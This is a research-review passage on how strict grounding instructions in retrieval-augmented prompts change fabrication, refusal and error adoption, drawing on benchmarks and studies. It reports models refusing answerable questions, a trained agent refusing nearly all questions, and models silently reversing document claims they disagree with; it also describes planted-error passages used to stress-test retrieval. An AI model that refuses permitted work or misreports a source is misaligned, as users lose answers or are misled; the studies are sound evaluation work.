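With the matched prompt, providing the facts raised F1 by 0.27 for three linked facts and by 0.15 for four. The 0.15 gain could be chance, because it is based on 12 questions. A researcher could easily make the original mistake of deleting the instruction to use the provided facts, because it looks pointless when no facts are provided.

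What a developer most needs to know is how the strict and permissive prompts compare when the facts are correct. The study included this comparison but could not produce a usable figure. The strict prompt required a line beginning with "Answer:", and the permissive prompt allowed free text. The scoring program looked for the "Answer:" line and, if it found none, tried to extract an answer from the text. The sign of the result depended on whether this second step was switched on:

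| How the program read the responses | Permissive minus strict F1 | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| "Answer:" line, otherwise free text | +0.045 | 0.005 |
| "Answer:" line only | −0.039 | 0.041 |

Both results are statistically significant and come from the same responses. The second step recovered answers from 76 responses, all to the permissive prompt. Collecting more responses would have made the two misleading figures more precise but would not have corrected them.

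Even a perfect scoring program could not have separated the effect of the restriction from that of the request for evidence, because the strict prompt contained both. Asking for evidence can itself change the answer. In a separate test with the strict restriction in both prompts, requiring the evidence before the answer lowered F1 by 0.021 and raised the share of accurate citations by 0.028.

Deciding which contexts were sufficient was also difficult. The author tried limiting the comparison to questions whose facts included the correct answer, but the check looked only for the answer's text. Of the 11 such questions that required three linked facts, three contained the text without the chain of facts that led to it. The strict prompt appeared to do the most harm on these three, but a model that declines to answer them is following its instructions correctly, even though its refusal counts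 as a failure.

### Credit without a comparison

Bal and Puhan (2026), in *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested five retrieval methods on 250 biomedical questions, with GPT-4o-mini writing the answers. They used the same prompt throughout, so their results cannot be used to compare instructions. The prompt told the model to base its answer entirely on the retrieved documents, cite each claim, add nothing from elsewhere and report when the evidence was insufficient.

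Average faithfulness was between 0.893 and 0.902 for all five retrieval methods. Bal and Puhan credit the prompt, arguing that it suppresses hallucination whichever method supplies the documents. The similar scores suggest that the choice among these methods had little effect on faithfulness, but the prompt's contribution is unknown because every condition used it. GPT-4o-mini might have scored 0.90 with a plain request to answer from the documents. It also judged its own answers and may have been lenient.

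The condition with no documents casts more doubt on the scores because it had the highest faithfulness in the study, 0.978. Bal and Puhan explain this as an artefact of the metric, which is based on finding claims that contradict the context. No claim can contradict an empty context. They cite this result as a reason not to read faithfulness scores alone.

The artefact also affects how to read the 0.90, because a metric that penalises only contradictions ignores unsupported additions. In the library example, it would penalise the claim about two renewals but not the 10-dollar cap on fines or the Sunday closing, so the answer would score 3/4 instead of 1/4. The biomedical answers could therefore contain many added details and still score about 0.90.

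### What remains with the instruction in place

Public leaderboards measure how often models' answers still fail under a strict instruction. These failures show that the instruction is not enough to prevent fabrication, but the leaderboards don't include matching runs without it, so they can't show how much it helped.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes a test called FACTS Grounding v2. Each prompt contains a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request that needs a long answer, and an instruction to use only the document. The documents cover fields such as finance, medicine and law. The prompt writers avoided tasks that needed expert knowledge, mathematics or logical reasoning, so the test mainly measures whether answers stay within the document.

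Two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, judge each answer. An answer fails if it contains even one unsupported claim or is too vague to meet the request. The score is the percentage of answers that pass, averaged over the two judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 74.2% ± 2 points. GPT-5 scored 69.6%, Claude 4.5 Opus 62.1%, GPT-5.1 50.0% and o3 36.2%.

A score of 74.2% means that about a quarter of the answers failed, but the share of fabricated claims could be much smaller. If each answer contained 20 independent claims and every failure came from an unsupported claim, fabricating 1.5% of claims would produce this score. The actual number of claims per answer is unknown, and some of the failed answers were vague but contained no fabrication.

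The judges were also stricter than people. Human raters approved 79% of a test set of 320 answers. Based on Cheng and colleagues' accuracy figures, Gemini 2.5 Flash would have approved about 77% of them and GPT-5 about 64%. The leaderboard may therefore overstate the failure rate by several points, and its ranking of the models is probably more reliable than its scores.

A model can improve at other kinds of accuracy without improving at grounding. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Pro made 35% fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Pro when answering from memory and 55% fewer when using a search tool. But on FACTS Grounding v2, Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.0%, about five points lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

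The company Vectara runs a leaderboard of hallucination rates in models' summaries of more than 7,700 articles. Its prompt is about as strict as any in use: "Do not infer. Do not use your internal knowledge." The prompt also includes a fixed sentence for declining. A Vectara detection model scores each summary from 0 to 1, and the hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5. The rate excludes refusals, so refusing difficult articles could improve a model's result. Vectara publishes the share of articles each model summarised to make this visible.

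When Vectara introduced the current set of articles, the lowest rate was 3.3%, for the small model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Gemini 3 Pro was at 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were above 10%. Rates were higher for longer and more complex articles. Summarizing requires no outside knowledge, so one might expect a strict instruction to be easiest to follow in this task.

Vectara has a second leaderboard, which Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, describe. It covers question answering and the conversion of data into text as well as summaries. The judge is a language model that sees examples of hallucinations marked by people. *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) gives rates for twelve models, from 6.26% to 20.74%. Three of these models also appear in FACTS Grounding v2, with far higher failure rates:

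| Model | Failed answers, FACTS Grounding v2 | Hallucination rate, Vectara's second leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.8% | 6.65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.1% | 6.26% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.4% | 11.94% |

GPT-4.1 does much worse than the two Gemini models in both columns. The rates depend on the task, the length of the answers, the judge and whether a vague reply counts as a failure, so a developer can't assume another system will have similar rates.

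*The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* provides a more recent figure, from tests of models including Claude Sonnet 4.6. Under the strict prompt, an average of 85% of the facts the models cited as evidence matched a fact in the context, rising to about 90% when the context was in ordinary prose. Some of the mismatches may be scoring errors. The scoring program initially gave no credit for correct citations in one of the formats, and fixing this raised that format's score from 0.686 to 0.839. Still, the models were copying from a list of about 50 facts and had been told to cite only facts from that list.

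### Conditions of a fair test

A fair test changes one instruction and keeps everything else the same. For the library, both prompts could read "Answer the question about the leaflet below in no more than three sentences. If you cannot answer, write 'No answer'." Only one would add "Do not use any information that is not in the leaflet." Both prompts then specify how to abstain, so a program can recognise an abstention in either set of answers.

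The researcher should test both prompts on the same questions and passages, which means saving the retrieved passages and reusing them. The model version has to stay fixed too. Three of the six model names in the Wikidata study were aliases, which a company can point to a newer version at any time. If a model's output varies between runs, the researcher should run each question several times under each prompt.

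If the developer also wants to ask for evidence, the test needs four prompts:

| | No evidence requested | Evidence requested |
|---|---|---|
| **No restriction** | A | B |
| **Restriction** | C | D |

Comparing A with C gives the effect of the restriction alone, and comparing B with D shows whether it has the same effect when the model must list its evidence. The Wikidata study proposes this design and recommends that researchers first check the scoring method on responses in every format.

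The test should include questions that the passages answer and questions that they don't. If every question were unanswerable, a model that always abstained would get a perfect score. Someone has to read the passages to confirm which questions they answer, because searching for the answer's text is not enough. The smaller the difference the developer wants to detect, the more questions the test needs.

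A checker should count the fabricated claims without knowing which prompt produced each answer. It helps to report both the share of claims that are fabricated and the share of answers that contain a fabrication, because a restriction may also make answers shorter. Suppose each claim has an independent 5% chance of being fabricated under either prompt, but the restriction cuts the average answer from eight claims to four. The share of answers with a fabrication would fall from about 34% to 19%, although each claim would be no more reliable.

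## What a stricter instruction costs

A model that follows a strict grounding instruction may decline to answer a question that the context does answer, and it may repeat an error in the context that it could have corrected from memory.

### Refusing questions that the context answers

*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël et al., 2026) tested four open-weight models on 100 expert-written questions about criminal law in Victoria, Australia. The prompt told the models to use only the supplied passages. In seven conditions, the passages included one that supported the answer, usually among others that did not. In five more, the researchers removed that passage and everything else on its topic, so the models should have refused to answer.

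An answer counted as ideal if it was fully supported, correct and complete. The models gave ideal answers 61.0% of the time when the supporting passage was present, and refused correctly 81.9% of the time when it was absent. Both figures depended on how the researchers chose the irrelevant passages:

| Irrelevant passages | Attempted answers, supporting passage present | Ideal answers, supporting passage present | Correct refusals, supporting passage absent |
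|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2% | 67.2% | – |
| Neighbouring sections | 79.0% | 64.5% | – |
| Random | 78.5% | 64.0% | 95.0% |
| BM25 | 75.0% | 61.8% | 74.0% |
| Contriever | 72.8% | 57.5% | 76.8% |
| Nomic | 75.0% | 57.5% | 73.8% |
| GloVe | 70.2% | 54.5% | 90.0% |

BM25 ranks passages by the words they share with the question, and the three methods below it rank them by similarity of meaning. The models nearly always refused when the passages were random. When BM25, Contriever or Nomic picked passages close to the topic, the models answered about a quarter of the time even though the passages didn't support an answer. A working retriever also returns passages close to the topic, so refusal rates in practice will probably be nearer the lower figures.

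The models also refused too often. Even when the prompt contained only the supporting passage, almost a fifth of their responses were refusals or unusable text. Adding GloVe passages reduced ideal answers from 67.2% to 54.5%, and refusals appear to explain most of that drop. The share of attempted answers that were ideal fell from 83% to 78%. If it had stayed at 83%, the fall in attempts would still have reduced ideal answers to about 58%. Franzone and colleagues instead attribute most of the decline to the quality of the attempts.

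Models sometimes refuse because they read the context too literally. One question was whether a judge must excuse a juror who knows the accused. According to the passage, the court may excuse a potential juror who cannot be impartial. One model correctly answered no, because the passage permits excusal but does not require it. Another replied that the context was insufficient. A clause in the instruction allowing deductions from the text might have prevented that refusal, though the study did not test one.

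The study used the same instruction throughout, so it cannot show how many refusals the instruction caused. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) tested three small models on 1,000 questions, first with a prompt that restricted them to the context, then with the same prompt plus a rule to abstain if the context did not contain enough information. When the passages supported the answer, the rule cut the share of questions answered from 91.7% to 79.3%. Of the 378 answers the models withdrew, 45.8% had been correct. The true share is probably higher, because exact-match scoring would have rejected some correct answers that were worded differently.

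Even without the rule, the models rarely answered when the answer was missing. They did so for about 6% of such questions on average, and most of these errors came from one model on one question set. The rule reduced this to 0.3%. It therefore prevented about six answers the models should not have given per 100 questions with missing answers, but lost about six correct answers per 100 questions whose answers were present.

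### Weighing lost answers against prevented errors

The trade-off was less favourable in a medical test. Sinha and McDonald (2026), in *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports*, gave 13 models 614 questions, a quarter of which the reports did not answer. They kept the instruction the same but added an unanswerable question to the two answerable examples in the prompt. The models then answered 14.3% of the unanswerable questions, down from 17.1%, but over-abstention rose from 10.5% to 14.2%. They lost about three good answers for each false answer they avoided.

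The withdrawn answers had been nearly as accurate as the ones the models kept, with an average F1 of 0.70 against 0.75. The example seems to have made the models more reluctant to answer in general, with little sign that it helped them recognise which questions they could not answer from the report. Over-abstention rose in 12 of the 13 models, but false answers fell in only seven, and LLaMA 4 Scout alone accounted for 34 of the net reduction of 55.

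Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on the relative cost of the two errors and on how often the context lacks the answer. Let $u$ be the share of questions that the context cannot answer, $\Delta f$ the fall in the rate of false answers to those questions, and $\Delta r$ the rise in the rate of refusals on the others. If a false answer costs $C_f$ and a needless refusal costs $C_r$, the stricter prompt pays off when

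$$\frac{C_f}{C_r} > \frac{(1-u)\,\Delta r}{u\,\Delta f}.$$

With the radiology figures, the right-hand side is about 4, so a strict prompt is justified only if a false answer is at least about four times as harmful as a needless refusal. That seems plausible for a clinician, who can read the report after a refusal but may act on a false answer. If only 5% of questions were unanswerable and the rates stayed the same, the threshold would rise to about 25. A strict prompt is therefore harder to justify when the retriever nearly always finds the right passage.

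The same trade-off arises in training. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) reports that a reward of just 0.05 for refusing made a search agent trained from scratch refuse 99.9% of questions. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), which measures over-abstention separately from other errors, found large differences between models, so a developer who switches models should measure over-abstention again.

Better information about whether a search has failed can reduce the accuracy lost to a stricter instruction. In *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026), a search tool that reported and explained its failures cut invented answers by 84% in three models, with no loss of accuracy on answerable questions. But failures are hard to detect, and with realistic detection methods, a tool that catches more failed searches also rejects more good ones.

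### Adopting errors from documents

Researchers can measure the second cost by planting an error and checking whether the model repeats it. Zhou and colleagues did this with fifteen systems in *RAG-Stress*, the study in which an edited passage led a model to answer "Uncharted" instead of "Tomb Raider". They tested the original and edited passages under two policies. The strict policy made the documents the primary source of truth "even if the documents appear mistaken". The permissive policy was to "prefer your own knowledge if the documents conflict with well-known facts". Under the permissive policy, the model in the example kept "Tomb Raider".

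Let $K$ be the set of questions that a model answers correctly with no documents. For each question $q$ in $K$, let $a_q^*$ be the correct answer, $a_q^-$ the planted one, and $\hat a_q$ the model's response to the edited passage. The misleading rate is

$$\mathrm{MR} = \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{q \in K} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat a_q \text{ matches } a_q^- \text{ and does not match } a_q^*\big],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Limiting the count to $K$ leaves out questions that the model would have got wrong anyway. Since $K$ differs from model to model, comparing the two policies within one model is safer than ranking the models.

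The fifteen systems were seven commercial models, four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and four search agents trained with reinforcement learning. All of them had a higher misleading rate under the strict policy on each of three question sets. The average gap ranged from 10.9 percentage points on SearchQA to 13.5 on HotpotQA, whose questions require several linked facts. The table gives results for four systems on the trivia set, averaged over three positions of the answer within the passage:

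| System | Misleading rate, permissive | Misleading rate, strict | Accuracy with correct passages, permissive | Accuracy with correct passages, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.9% | 15.9% | 93.5% | 92.9% |
| GPT-5.6 | 8.3% | 20.3% | 93.6% | 91.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 26.0% | 38.3% | 76.8% | 78.0% |
| Search-R1 | 41.3% | 49.6% | 84.2% | 83.0% |

When the passages were correct, average accuracy across the fifteen systems differed by less than one point between the two policies on each question set. A developer who compared the policies only on correct passages would have no reason to suspect that one of them more than doubled GPT-5.6's rate of adopting planted errors.

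Even under the permissive policy, which told models to prefer well-known facts, the search agent Search-R1 adopted the planted answer on about four questions in ten. Such agents may have learned in training to trust whatever a search returns, but they differ from the other systems in too many ways for this comparison to show it.

The gap between policies persisted in further checks. With two rewordings of each policy, it stayed between 7.8 and 11.6 points for the two models tested. Human annotators judged that 88.1% of a sample of 1,000 edited passages met all the quality criteria, such as fluency and support for the planted answer. Excluding the passages that failed slightly widened the gap. On medical exam questions in English, GPT-5.6 adopted the planted answer 21.4% of the time under the strict policy and 9.8% under the permissive one. All fifteen systems showed a gap in the same direction,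 in both English and Chinese.

These figures may overstate the harm from an ordinary grounding instruction. The strict policy explicitly told models to follow documents that seemed mistaken, a requirement many published instructions do not include. The models also had to return one short answer, so they could not abstain or point out a conflict.

### Does deference also correct the model?

Deferring to documents under a strict policy should also help a model accept corrections when its memory is wrong or out of date. Zhou and colleagues tested this in a separate audit of 500 trivia questions, using compressed versions of two small models. They measured harmful override, which is how often a model that was right without documents adopted the planted error. They also measured beneficial correction, which is how often a model that was wrong without documents answered correctly when given a correct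 passage.

| Model and measure | Permissive | Strict | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, harmful override | 50.5% | 64.5% | +14.0 (11.1 to 17.0) |
| Llama-3-8B, beneficial correction | 72.4% | 70.4% | −2.1 (−5.1 to 1.0) |
| Qwen3-8B, harmful override | 54.2% | 63.8% | +9.7 (6.8 to 12.6) |
| Qwen3-8B, beneficial correction | 72.9% | 73.0% | +0.1 (−1.5 to 1.8) |

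The strict policy clearly increased harmful override, but the audit did not establish any gain in beneficial correction. The intervals are consistent with a gain of one or two points at most. One likely reason is that the permissive policy told models to prefer their own knowledge over the passage only on well-known facts. A model that gets a trivia question wrong often has low confidence in its answer, so it accepts the passage under either policy.

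A strict policy might help more where models confidently give outdated answers, which the audit did not test separately. Trivia also favours the permissive policy because models can answer much of it from training. They can answer much less about one company's refund rules that way, so a strict policy has less to override.

Letting the model abstain reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. Setiawan also gave the three small models a passage with a planted error among four passages that lacked the answer, and counted any answer as a failure. The abstention rule cut the share of questions answered from 58.2% to 41.6%, and 63% of the remaining answers repeated the planted error. Under the rule, the model checks whether the context contains enough information, and a passage with a wrong name in it appears to contain enough.

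Setiawan then tried a second step, which compared the model's answer with its answer without documents and abstained if the two confidently disagreed. Only 13.3% of the misleading questions still got an answer. But the model's memory was an unreliable check on the documents, so over-abstention got much worse, and the share of well-supported questions answered fell to 33.4%.

### A misprint in the library leaflet

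Suppose a misprint in the library's leaflet changes the loan period from 21 days to 12, and someone asks how long they can keep a book. The table shows what a model should return under each of the three earlier library instructions.

| Version | Model knows nothing else about this library | Model learned "21 days" in training |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive | "12 days" | "21 days", if it is confident |
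| Middling | "The leaflet gives 12 days." | "The leaflet gives 12 days. Other information I have gives 21, so please check with the library." |
| Strict | "12 days" | "12 days" |

The first column is more realistic for a small library. None of the instructions helps there, because neither the leaflet nor the model contains the right number. General knowledge doesn't help much either, since a 12-day loan is unusual but possible.

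In the second column, the permissive version gives the right answer, but the reader cannot tell that it contradicts the leaflet.

Now suppose the leaflet is correct because the library shortened its loans from 21 days to 12 last month. The model has the same leaflet and memory as before, so it gives the same answers, but this time "12 days" is right and the permissive answer is out of date. A borrower who relied on the permissive answer would return the book nine days late and owe $1.80. The model can't distinguish a misprint from a new rule, and only the answer given under the middling version shows readers that there is something to check. However, if the model's memory is often outdated, readers will see many false alarms and may start to ignore them.

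### Matching the wording to the use

*Shaping the Document, Not the Model* (2026) assumes that a model should answer from the document whether it updates, corrects or contradicts what the model learned. This is the right standard when the document is the authority. A lawyer who asks what notice period a contract specifies needs the period in the contract, even if it is unusual. An employee who proofreads the library's leaflet needs the model to report "12 days", because a silent correction would hide the misprint. The model's memory of an organisation's own rules is also likely to be older and less specific than the documents.

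The case for a permissive instruction is strongest when the user wants to know what is true and the documents are only evidence. Someone who asks about a drug interaction wants the correct answer, even if the retrieved web page is wrong. Setiawan cites an estimate that roughly a quarter of contexts retrieved from the web contain conflicting information, so such errors are unlikely to be rare.

These wordings would suit the different uses:

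| What the user needs | Wording |
|---|---|
| The text as written | Report what the document states, even if it appears mistaken. Do not correct it. |
| An organisation's current rule | Answer only from the documents. If a rule appears mistaken or two documents disagree, give the stated rules and point out the problem. |
| The truth about a general question | Use the documents as evidence. If they conflict with well-established facts, explain the conflict and label anything you add from outside them. |

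The last wording depends on the model labelling its additions correctly. In *GRACE*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained models to do something similar when evidence is missing. The model either quotes the supporting evidence before its answer, or marks the answer as a best effort from memory and warns that it may be wrong. Training rewards the model for choosing the right format but not for answering correctly from memory, to avoid encouraging reliance on memory. The best-effort format preserves a possibly useful answer that a strict prompt would suppress. It does not address misprints, because a passage with the misprint "12 days" still contains all the evidence the model needs to answer.

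## Why some fabrication survives the instruction

A model with a strict grounding instruction can still fabricate. It may fail to detect that the context lacks the answer, or state a rule more firmly than the source does. It may also answer from memory, or alter a claim that it was trained to avoid. Better wording of the instruction helps with some of these problems much more than with others.

### Noticing that the answer is missing

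An instruction to abstain works only if the model can tell when the context is insufficient to answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context $C$ as sufficient for a question $Q$ if some answer $A'$ is plausible given the information in $C$. In one of the paper's examples, the question is what country Ali lives in. A context that states only that Ali lives in Paris is insufficient, because Ali could live in Paris, Texas. It becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille.

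This definition doesn't require knowing the correct answer, so a system can apply it to live questions. For the same reason, a wrong passage, such as the leaflet with the misprint, can count as sufficient.

Joren and colleagues labelled 115 difficult pairs of questions and contexts by hand, according to whether the context was sufficient to answer the question. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example, reproduced 93% of the labels. They then used Gemini to sort questions from three public datasets in the same way and tested several models on them. Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 did well when the context was sufficient, but often gave wrong answers instead of abstaining when it was not. Gemini could therefore judge sufficiency well when that was its only task, but often didn't apply that ability when answering questions.

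The leading models also correctly answered 35% to 62% of the questions with insufficient context. These answers count as successes on an accuracy test, but they are fabrications if the model presents them as coming from the context. Joren and colleagues were not testing strict prompts, since their ideal system combines the context with the model's own knowledge.

Newer models still have trouble noticing that evidence is missing. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 27 models on questions about the video game Minecraft. The retriever searched a copy of the game's wiki from 31 March 2025. That copy contained the answers to 700 questions, while another 300 concerned facts from pages created later. One of the 300 was how many armour points copper horse armour provides (the correct answer is 4). The retrieved pages covered only leather, iron, gold and diamond armour. Gemma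 4 31B replied that the context did not contain the answer, while Qwen3 32B said that copper horse armour did not exist and would therefore provide 0 points.

Thakur and colleagues counted a response to one of the 300 questions as correct only if the model acknowledged that it lacked the information. On average, models did so 17.1% of the time with no documents and 56.4% after one search. When models could request up to two more searches, the rate fell to 46.4%, while accuracy on the answerable questions barely changed (68.5% to 69.3%). For example, GPT-OSS 120B abstained after the first search on a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube, but a later search returned a passage about Magma Cubes, and the model used it to answer. Further searching may make such mistakes more likely by adding passages that are close to the topic, although the study can't separate that effect from other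 parts of the procedure.

Larger models answered more accurately, but neither size nor release date correlated significantly with correct abstention. A developer can't assume a newer model will abstain correctly more often. Twenty of the 27 models were open-weight, so the finding is less informative about the largest commercial models. The 56.4% figure also does not estimate how often models would abstain under a strict instruction, because the prompt allowed them to use their own knowledge. A context-only prompt made them decline many of the answerable questions.

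In Setiawan's study of small models, the planted errors may also have led to some fabrication. Most of the answers given under the abstention rule repeated the error, as a model faithful to the passage would. But about a third of them, or roughly 14% of all questions with a planted error, matched neither the planted answer nor the correct one. Some of these may be variant spellings of the planted name. The rest suggest that a plausible passage can prompt a model to answer even when the model doesn't copy from it.

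### Claims stronger than the source

*When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) compared a basic prompt, which only introduced the reference material, with the same prompt plus a grounding instruction. The instruction was to answer only from the material and to point out any part of the question it did not cover. Each question had three parts, and the material covered one, two or all three. In one case, a student asks whether an overseas degree qualifies for a course, what English test score it requires and whether a 70% average is enough.

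Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B each answered 30 cases five times. Two judge models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, then checked the same answers. The table shows the share of parts with an unsupported claim, with the Haiku judge's figure first and the Sonnet judge's second:

| Model and prompt | Parts the material did not cover | Parts the material covered |
|---|---|---|
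| Claude Haiku 4.5, basic | 71% / 85% | 25% / 56% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, with instruction | 0% / 2% | 2% / 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, basic | 90% / 93% | 26% / 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with instruction | 6% / 9% | 8% / 19% |

The right-hand column shows what an instruction does when the context contains the answer, which the Wikidata study could not show. Unsupported claims fell by more than half for both models, whichever judge checked them. But according to the stronger judge, more than one in six covered parts still contained an unsupported claim.

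Most of the remaining errors made the source sound more definite than it was, and few introduced a new fact. One answer to a question about using a bot was "No", although the material said that many job sites prohibit bots. Another gave 6.5 as the required score, although the material said that most programmes require it. Similarly, if the library's leaflet said that most loans last 21 days, "You can keep your book for 21 days" would be too strong for a borrower with a short-loan book.

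A ban on outside knowledge does little to stop a model from dropping a qualification, because the model is still using the source. An instruction to preserve words such as "most" and "may" is an obvious remedy, but Mohammadi did not test one.

The study is small, and one person wrote the cases, the marking rules and the human labels. On a sample of 30 parts from answers given with the instruction, the human labels matched the Haiku judge's on 20 and the Sonnet judge's on 22. The drop in answers to uncovered parts is much too large for such disagreements to explain, but the 17% and 19% are rough estimates.

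### When memory overrides the passage

A model can also give an answer it learned in training instead of the one in the context. If it attributes that answer to the document, the claim is fabricated even when the answer is true.

*Quantifying Prior Dominance in RAG Systems* (Or, 2026) reports that some models override the retrieved passage in almost half of the cases where it conflicts with their prior knowledge. The study used 1,000 questions from each of three public datasets and replaced the correct answer in each passage with an invented name. The prompt told the models to answer strictly from the retrieved text. GPT-4o-mini overrode the passage in 47.1% of cases and Qwen2.5-72B in 42.5%.

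These percentages depend on an unusual definition of an override. Or did not compare the models' written answers with the two names. The study instead appears to count an override whenever the model still gives the original answer enough probability. If that answer consists of the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_k$, the condition is

$$\left(\prod_{i=1}^{k} P(y_i \mid y_{<i}, Q, C)\right)^{1/k} > 0.05.$$

The left-hand side is an average probability per token, and each token's probability is calculated as if the model had already written the earlier ones. This makes the threshold easy to pass. Suppose a passage names Bosco as the halftime performer, and the model gives "Lady" a probability of only 0.003 as the first word. After "Lady", the probability of "Gaga" is much higher, say 0.95. The average is $\sqrt{0.003 \times 0.95}$, or about 0.053, so this counts as an override even though the model would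 write "Lady Gaga" only about three times in a thousand.

The results without documents also suggest that the threshold is too low. The figures are the share of questions on which the original answer passed it:

| Model | No documents | Passage with a replaced answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 53.6% | 34.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.9% | 33.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55.9% | 42.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.0% | 47.1% |

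By this measure, the smallest model had learned nearly as many answers as one 48 times its size. The study also limited outputs to five tokens, which leaves little room for a model to abstain or point out a conflict.

The 47.1% therefore doesn't contradict studies that found near-complete obedience. One example is the Wikidata study's test with no facts, which scored what the models wrote and offered no competing answer. Or's result shows that the remembered answer often keeps some probability after the model reads a conflicting passage, but it doesn't show how often the model would write that answer.

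Comparisons within the table are more informative, because the same threshold applied to every model. The figure with a replaced answer is about 65% of the figure without documents for the two small models, and 76% for the two larger ones. Larger models may therefore be more likely to keep their memorized answers. The gap between GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-72B could simply reflect how many answers each had memorized.

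*RAG-Stress*, which scored written answers, provides better evidence of overrides because GPT-5.6 adopted only about a fifth of the planted trivia answers, even under the strict policy. On many of the other questions it probably gave the answer it remembered, though the unedited parts of a passage may also have pointed to that answer.

### Claims that training discourages

After a model has learned from a large body of general text, developers train it further to follow instructions, give helpful answers and avoid harm. This post-training can make the model less likely to repeat a false or offensive claim, even when its task is only to report what a document states.

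Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, tested this with 940 pairs of documents. The two documents in a pair were identical except for one claim, which each presented as the conclusion of a large study. One version made a claim that models generally accept, for example that infants should sleep on their backs. The other made a conflicting claim, that they should sleep on their stomachs. The prompt asked for a one-sentence summary, and a judge model classified the result. A summary counted as faithful if it reported the claim unchanged, with or without a separate disclaimer. The measure is

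$$\text{FaithGap} = \text{FaithRate}(\text{confirming}) - \text{FaithRate}(\text{opposing}),$$

where "confirming" documents are those the model agrees with and "opposing" documents are those it disagrees with. A gap of zero means that agreement makes no difference. All 22 models and training checkpoints had a positive gap, ranging from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. Some of the results were:

| Model | Faithful, confirming | Faithful, opposing | FaithGap (points) |
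|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.1% | 89.9% | 7.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 95.7% | 69.6% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 99.0% | 83.2% | 15.8 |
| GPT-4o | 99.1% | 78.6% | 20.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.0% | 66.7% | 32.3 |

The high rates on confirming documents show that the models were able to do the task.

The most serious failure is silent inversion, in which the summary reverses a document's claim without indicating the change. For example, a model might report that a study found it safest for infants to sleep on their backs when the study states the opposite. The advice is good, but the summary misleads a reader who wanted to know what the document contained.

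FaithGap counts refusals and hedged wording as failures, as well as fabrication, so it is not a fabrication rate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap in the table, but it refused to summarise 46.6% of the opposing documents on safety topics, such as health misinformation and social bias, and silently inverted only 1.3% of them. GPT-4o had a smaller gap but silently inverted 14.5%, which is worse for a reader worried about fabrication.

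Zahraei and colleagues measured the gap after successive stages of post-training. Tulu-3 70B, an open model with published checkpoints, had a gap of 4.2 points after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses. The next stage was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to favour the better one. After DPO, the gap rose to 31.2 points, and silent inversions on safety topics rose from 6.2% to 46.9%.

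Safety training explains only part of this. The researchers trained their own 8-billion-parameter model with and without safety examples. Removing the safety examples improved faithfulness on safety topics by 7.5 points after DPO, but the overall gap only fell from 21.8 to 20.2 points. The gap still averaged 16.8 points for documents about mathematics and plain facts, compared with 30.7 for safety topics. Those documents raise no safety issue, so the model's own knowledge is the likelier cause. The gap was close to zero for contested political and historical questions, on which models may not strongly favor one answer.

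Silent inversion may be rare with ordinary documents. Zahraei and colleagues also gave seven models 328 real posts containing health misinformation. With the plain summary prompt, 37.2% to 45.7% of summaries were unfaithful, depending on the model, mostly because they hedged the claim. Across this prompt and a second one that asked for reasoning, only two of 4,592 responses were silent inversions. The posts' claims were less forceful than those in the invented studies, which may be why the models softened them instead of reversing them.

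The plain prompt contained no grounding instruction, so the researchers tried adding one that told the model to report only what the document stated and to add no knowledge, opinion or judgement of its own. Across 90 combinations of model and category, the median gain in faithfulness on opposing documents was 5.8 points. GPT-4o improved by 17.5 points overall and Llama 3.1 70B by 17.2. But faithfulness fell in four of the fifteen models, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was still more than 20 points less faithful on opposing documents than on confirming ones.

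Gemma-3 12B fell the most, from 86.9% to 60.6% on documents about social bias. With the plain prompt, it had often reported the claim and added a separate disclaimer, which counted as faithful. The instruction banned the model's own judgement, so it stopped adding disclaimers and altered more of the claims themselves. A safer wording would tell the model to report the claim unchanged and allow a separate, labelled note of disagreement. This matters most for collections with claims a model is likely to reject, such as archives of misinformation or patients' own accounts of their symptoms.

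### Earlier answers in a conversation

The prompt for each new question usually includes the model's previous answers, so the model can draw on a fabricated claim in one answer when it writes the next. Suppose the library's model has told a borrower about an invented 10-dollar limit on fines. The borrower then asks what they owe for a book that is 60 days late. At the leaflet's rate of 20 cents a day, the fine is 12 dollars, but a model that relies on its earlier answer would reply 10. An instruction to use only "the information above" might seem to permit this.

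Naming the leaflet as the only source and explicitly excluding earlier answers would remove the ambiguity. Most of the tests described so far score one answer at a time, so they can't measure how often errors carry over from earlier answers or whether this wording prevents it.

### The limits of stronger wording

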